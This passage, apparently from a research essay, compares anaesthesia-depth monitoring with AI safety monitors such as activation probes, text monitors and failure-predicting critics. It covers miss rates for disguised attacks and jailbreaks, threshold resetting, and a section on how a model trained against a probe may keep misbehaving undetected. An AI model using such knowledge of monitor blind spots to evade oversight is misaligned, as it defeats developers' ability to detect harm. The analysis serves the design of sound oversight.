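where Y is the outcome, A the activations and O everything the model has read. Once someone knows O, the activations provide no further information about Y. An ideal reader of the same text could therefore do at least as well as any probe. Real text monitors are far from ideal, which leaves room for probes to win, but a better text monitor could remove the advantage.

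### Do not read silence as clearance

Five of the nine patients with definite awareness in BAG-RECALL had neither a high index nor a low gas concentration. An AI monitor's silence is more reassuring for some kinds of attack than for others. The results below come from applying the formula for a silent BIS monitor to the error rates that Kramár and colleagues published. Disguised attacks are requests that a language model rewrote as part of a story, and jailbreaks are known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

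| Monitor | Kind of attack | Attacks missed | Risk remaining after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | Short and plainly worded | 8.6% | 9% of the original risk |
| Selected probe | Disguised | 42.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Disguised | 20.7% | 21% |
| Mean probe | Jailbreaks | 70.5% | 71% |
| Mean probe | Long prompts | 99.1% | More than 99% |

A service that handles millions of prompts has to treat the ones its monitor does not flag as safe and let them through. The first row also shows that the lack of a flag can be good evidence. For plainly worded attacks, it lowers the risk by about nine-tenths when the selected probe is used. Developers can reasonably rely on it for kinds of attack on which they have measured the miss rate, but they should expect attackers to look for other kinds.

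### Reset thresholds for each population and after each update

In both anaesthesia and AI monitoring, a threshold chosen under one set of conditions can fail under another, so it needs to be reset when conditions change. Patients waking from xenon anaesthesia first responded to a voice at a median BIS of 44, a reading that would normally suggest surgical anaesthesia. The AI evidence is just as direct: one update to Mistral-7B raised a probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%.

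A monitor can also perform differently on different groups of tasks. At Gao's 5% threshold, the text monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of harmless AgentDojo cases overall but on 14% of those involving the workplace chat program Slack. The 14% comes from only two false alarms, so the true rate is very uncertain. The monitor's only two correct detections also came from Slack tasks.

Setting a separate threshold for each population is difficult in practice because there are many populations. To be 95% confident that a threshold flags no more than 5% of harmless cases, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases from each population, or 1,180 for twenty populations. Attackers can also exploit separate thresholds. If a monitor is more lenient towards security students, an attacker can pose as one, whereas a patient cannot pretend to have received xenon. Separate thresholds are safer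 for differences that users cannot choose, such as the model version.

Resetting the threshold after an update is easier, because the developer can run the same stored prompts again. Duan found that information available before an update helps predict which probes will degrade, so developers can check those first. But a new threshold may not restore sensitivity. Across Duan's updates, probes for high-stakes prompts typically lost 1.4 points of AUROC and 12 points of sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate. Moving the threshold would not have recovered those 12 points without raising the false-positive rate.

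### Show the components as well as the total

A BIS of 62 may mean that anaesthesia is too light or that the forehead muscles are tense, and the EMG display and raw EEG can help an anaesthetist decide which. A probe's total score is similarly ambiguous, but the monitor could also display the passages that contributed most to it. A reviewer could then see whether a request for an attack or a harmless block of code triggered the alarm.

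Extra information helps only if people use it. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial at two Swedish ambulance centres, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. When several low-priority patients were waiting, the software marked the one with the highest risk score, using red if the model was confident and orange if it was not.

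The marked patient proved to be the sickest, judged by vital signs measured later, in 79% of cases when the marker was red but only 67% when it was orange. Yet dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the marked patient almost as often for orange markers (80%) as for red ones (82%). They seem to have paid little attention to the colour or been unsure how to use it.

Explanations do not reliably prevent people from accepting a computer's recommendations too readily, a tendency called automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the others used paid online participants with no stake in the answer, so the bias may be weaker among professional reviewers than the overall count suggests.

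A probe's components are also harder to interpret than an EEG's. EEG power at 30–47 Hz measures something physical, but a single activation usually has no known meaning. The components are therefore likely to help an engineer investigating a fault more than a reviewer with ten seconds to decide.

### Decide in advance who does what when the alarm sounds

One man in the B-Aware trial was aware under anaesthesia while his index was about 80, and the alarm was usually off in that trial. NAP5 later noted that official advice gave anaesthetists no procedure for responding to a reading. Recent hospital trials of AI scores show that an accurate score may change little when nobody has decided what action it should prompt.

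In the MARS-ED trial, emergency doctors in Maastricht saw a score for each patient's risk of death within 31 days. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* explains that software calculated it from the patient's age, sex and laboratory results. The score's AUROC was 0.84, but according to ReachMD, a medical news site, doctors changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients. They saw the score after making a preliminary plan, and a high risk of death does not by itself indicate a different treatment. *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes a similar problem with a tool that predicted hospital admission. Doctors still had to wait for test results and specialists, and an early prediction was of little use when wards were crowded.

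Alerts from a remote team also had little effect on anaesthetists. *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, a trial of 26,254 surgical patients, found that staff who received this support measured blood glucose slightly more often but did not treat high glucose more often. A larger trial, *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia* (2025), found no significant effect on deaths or major complications. The team sent alerts about only about 2,000 of the more than 35,000 patients in the supported group, so even useful alerts might not have changed the overall rates.

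The amount of work a response requires can also influence the reviewer's judgement. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures and accepted more incorrect ones.

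The extra work did not make the group less accurate overall, because its members also rejected fewer correct figures. In a simple comparison, they were right 68% of the time and the others 66%, and a fuller analysis found no difference. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, but attitudes were not randomly assigned, and more than half the participants had not taken the attitude survey. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. The study suggests that reviewers at an AI company may confirm fewer alarms if they must write a report for each one they confirm.

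Alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding after too many false alarms, is harder to assess. Spangler and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how often dispatchers followed the score. But they estimated that the odds of following it fell by 2% each month, which would compound to a fall of about 60% over the nearly four years of the trial. The dispatchers also requested each comparison themselves, so the score never interrupted them as an alarm would.

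A fixed response to an alarm can do damage. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the critic, to predict when an AI agent was about to fail. Its AUROC was 0.94. When the critic raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The table gives the agents' success rates without the critic and with the best of four versions of the response.

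| Agent's model | Answering questions | General assistant tasks | Simulated household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The interruptions rescued some failing tasks and ruined others that would have succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues express the balance as:

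change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The response helps only if p, the agent's failure rate without the critic, is greater than d ÷ (r + d), where r is the share of failing tasks that the response rescues and d is the share of successful tasks that it ruins.

They propose estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 tasks. For Qwen on household tasks, p was 89.3%, r about 12% and d about 56%. At these rates, the response would help only if more than 82% of runs failed, and the formula gives a gain of 4.7 points. The full test found a gain of 2.8 points. A pilot this small can mislead. Judging by the percentages, d apparently came from only 16 successful runs, nine of which the critic ruined. A developer could still have used the pilot to foresee a loss as large as MiniMax's.

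### Judge the monitor by outcomes in randomised use

BIS tracked the dose of most anaesthetics and separated awake volunteers from unresponsive ones, yet it prevented no more awareness than a gas alarm. Low readings predicted death, but aiming for lighter anaesthesia did not clearly reduce deaths. The critic (AUROC 0.94) and the hospital score (AUROC 0.84) show the same gap between predicting an outcome and improving it.

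Rare harms make randomised trials difficult, but the sample size required need not rule them out. If one conversation in 100,000 leads to serious misuse and a monitor halves that rate, a trial would need about 4.7 million conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large chatbot service could collect that many, though no hospital could enrol as many patients. The developer would have to randomise users instead of conversations, since someone blocked in one conversation can start another.

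Counting the outcomes would be harder, because misuse often happens after the user has left the service and a successful deception may never come to light. For those harms, a trial might have to count something more visible, such as whether the model gave a usable answer to a forbidden question. The developer would then know whether the monitor stopped such answers, but not how much harm it prevented.

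### The case for a single score

People can act quickly on a single score. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers who saw the marker sent an ambulance a median of 96 seconds after asking for the comparison, versus 202 seconds for those who did not see it. Spangler and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, but the difference is large.

The score also led to a clear action, which was to send the first ambulance to the patient with the highest score. Dispatchers did this in 80.9% of cases when they could see the marker and 54.0% when they could not. With ties counted as correct, the first ambulance went to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with the marker and 62.5% without it, compared with 55.7% for a random choice. Always following the score would have achieved 72.2%, so more reliance on it would have helped in this trial.

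The improvement was barely statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues say that a different random seed for filling in missing data could make it non-significant. The trial compared one score with no score, so it does not show that one combined score works better than several separate ones.

Auditors benefit from a single score too. If a company records every score and the threshold it used at the time, an auditor can check which cases should have raised an alarm and recalculate the false-positive rate. That is much harder when a reviewer weighs several readings without recording how. The Swedish score, for example, combined four predicted outcomes with published weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and its source code is open.

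BIS shows that recording a score is not enough if its formula is secret. In 2023, *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* still described the index as partly based on the bispectrum, a year after Connor had found that it was not. An AI developer can act on a single total and also store its components for anyone who later has to explain a mistake.

### A model can adapt to its monitor

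A language model's activations can change if developers train it to get low scores from a probe, whereas a patient's brain does not learn to produce a lower index. After this training, the model may stop the unwanted behaviour, or it may continue it in a way that the probe no longer detects.

In the earlier example with three activations, the token's value was 2.5. If training moved the first activation, which has a weight of 2, from 1 to −0.25, the value would fall to 0. The model may still behave exactly as before if later layers can get the same information from other activations.

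The studies of model updates do not show how likely this is. Duan, and Shire and Kim, tested ordinary updates with no training against the probe, and Gao leaves adaptive attacks as an open problem. Duan did find that training a model to remove personal information did the most damage to probes for personal information, while training on refusals left the refusal probes fairly stable. Training on the behaviour a probe monitors can therefore make the probe unreliable, even without any pressure to evade it.

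The possibility of adaptation is a further reason not to treat the absence of an alarm as proof of safety. It also makes a separate text monitor more valuable, provided developers keep that monitor out of training. Resetting the threshold becomes less reassuring, because the probe could still have the correct false-positive rate on stored harmless prompts after it had stopped detecting harm. Attackers can exploit a published formula in a way patients cannot, so developers have a reason for secrecy that Aspect did not have, but they can still show the components to reviewers and auditors.

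### Developers can replay and plant cases

AI developers can record a system's activity, run the recording through several monitors, and insert cases they know are harmful. This makes it easier to reset thresholds and to compare a probe with a simple alternative than it is in anaesthesia, where an anaesthetist cannot repeat an operation with a different monitor or leave a patient conscious to test an alarm.

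Replay also reduces the need for randomised trials. Vasudev and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the critic, so they could count the tasks that succeeded without it but failed with it. A surgical trial can only compare groups, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have done without the monitor. Developers can also score recorded cases with the alarm disconnected, so that nobody responds to an alarm and prevents the failure it detected.

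Planted cases are useful only to the extent that they resemble real ones. Reflection AI's probe, for example, did worse on harmful sessions from real use than on synthetic ones. Developers can look for unexpected failures by reviewing a random sample of the conversations the monitor did not flag, but if one in 10,000 of these is harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time.

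### More kinds of failure, and often nobody watching

BIS is meant to measure one thing in one patient, whereas a company may want to detect cyberattacks, weapons requests, deception and cheating, each with its own probe. Ten independent probes with a false-positive rate of 1% each would together flag 9.6% of harmless conversations. Having several targets strengthens the case for separate components and thresholds rather than one combined score, because a moderate total could hide a very high score for weapons requests.

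An AI service can raise too many alarms for people to review each one. If a service received ten million ordinary prompts a day and flagged 0.7% of them, as Google's selected probe did in tests, it would raise 70,000 alarms a day. Reviewing each for one minute would take nearly 1,200 hours. Most responses to alarms therefore have to be automatic, so it is essential to choose them in advance and test whether they do harm.

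If nobody is watching, showing the score's components during an alarm is pointless, although they remain useful in the records. Any benefit that comes from drawing an anaesthetist's attention to the patient also disappears. The people who chose the threshold and decided that the absence of an alarm was good enough could still rely too much on the monitor.

### A missed case may cost far more

Awareness during anaesthesia can cause one patient lasting harm, whereas a missed cyberattack could harm thousands of people. Kramár and colleagues weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Because the weight applies to rates, one missed attack would count about as much as 1,000 false alarms if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack. That may be reasonable for everyday misuse, but not for an attack that could kill many people.

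Higher stakes strengthen the case against taking the absence of an alarm to mean that all is well, and they justify paying for a second monitor that adds only a little sensitivity. They weaken the case for choosing a cheaper monitor that performs about as well on average, because the two monitors may miss different attacks. They also rule out a trial that leaves half of all users unmonitored. Anaesthetists faced a milder version of this problem in BAG-RECALL and gave both groups an alarm. An AI company could similarly assign each user at random to one of two monitors.
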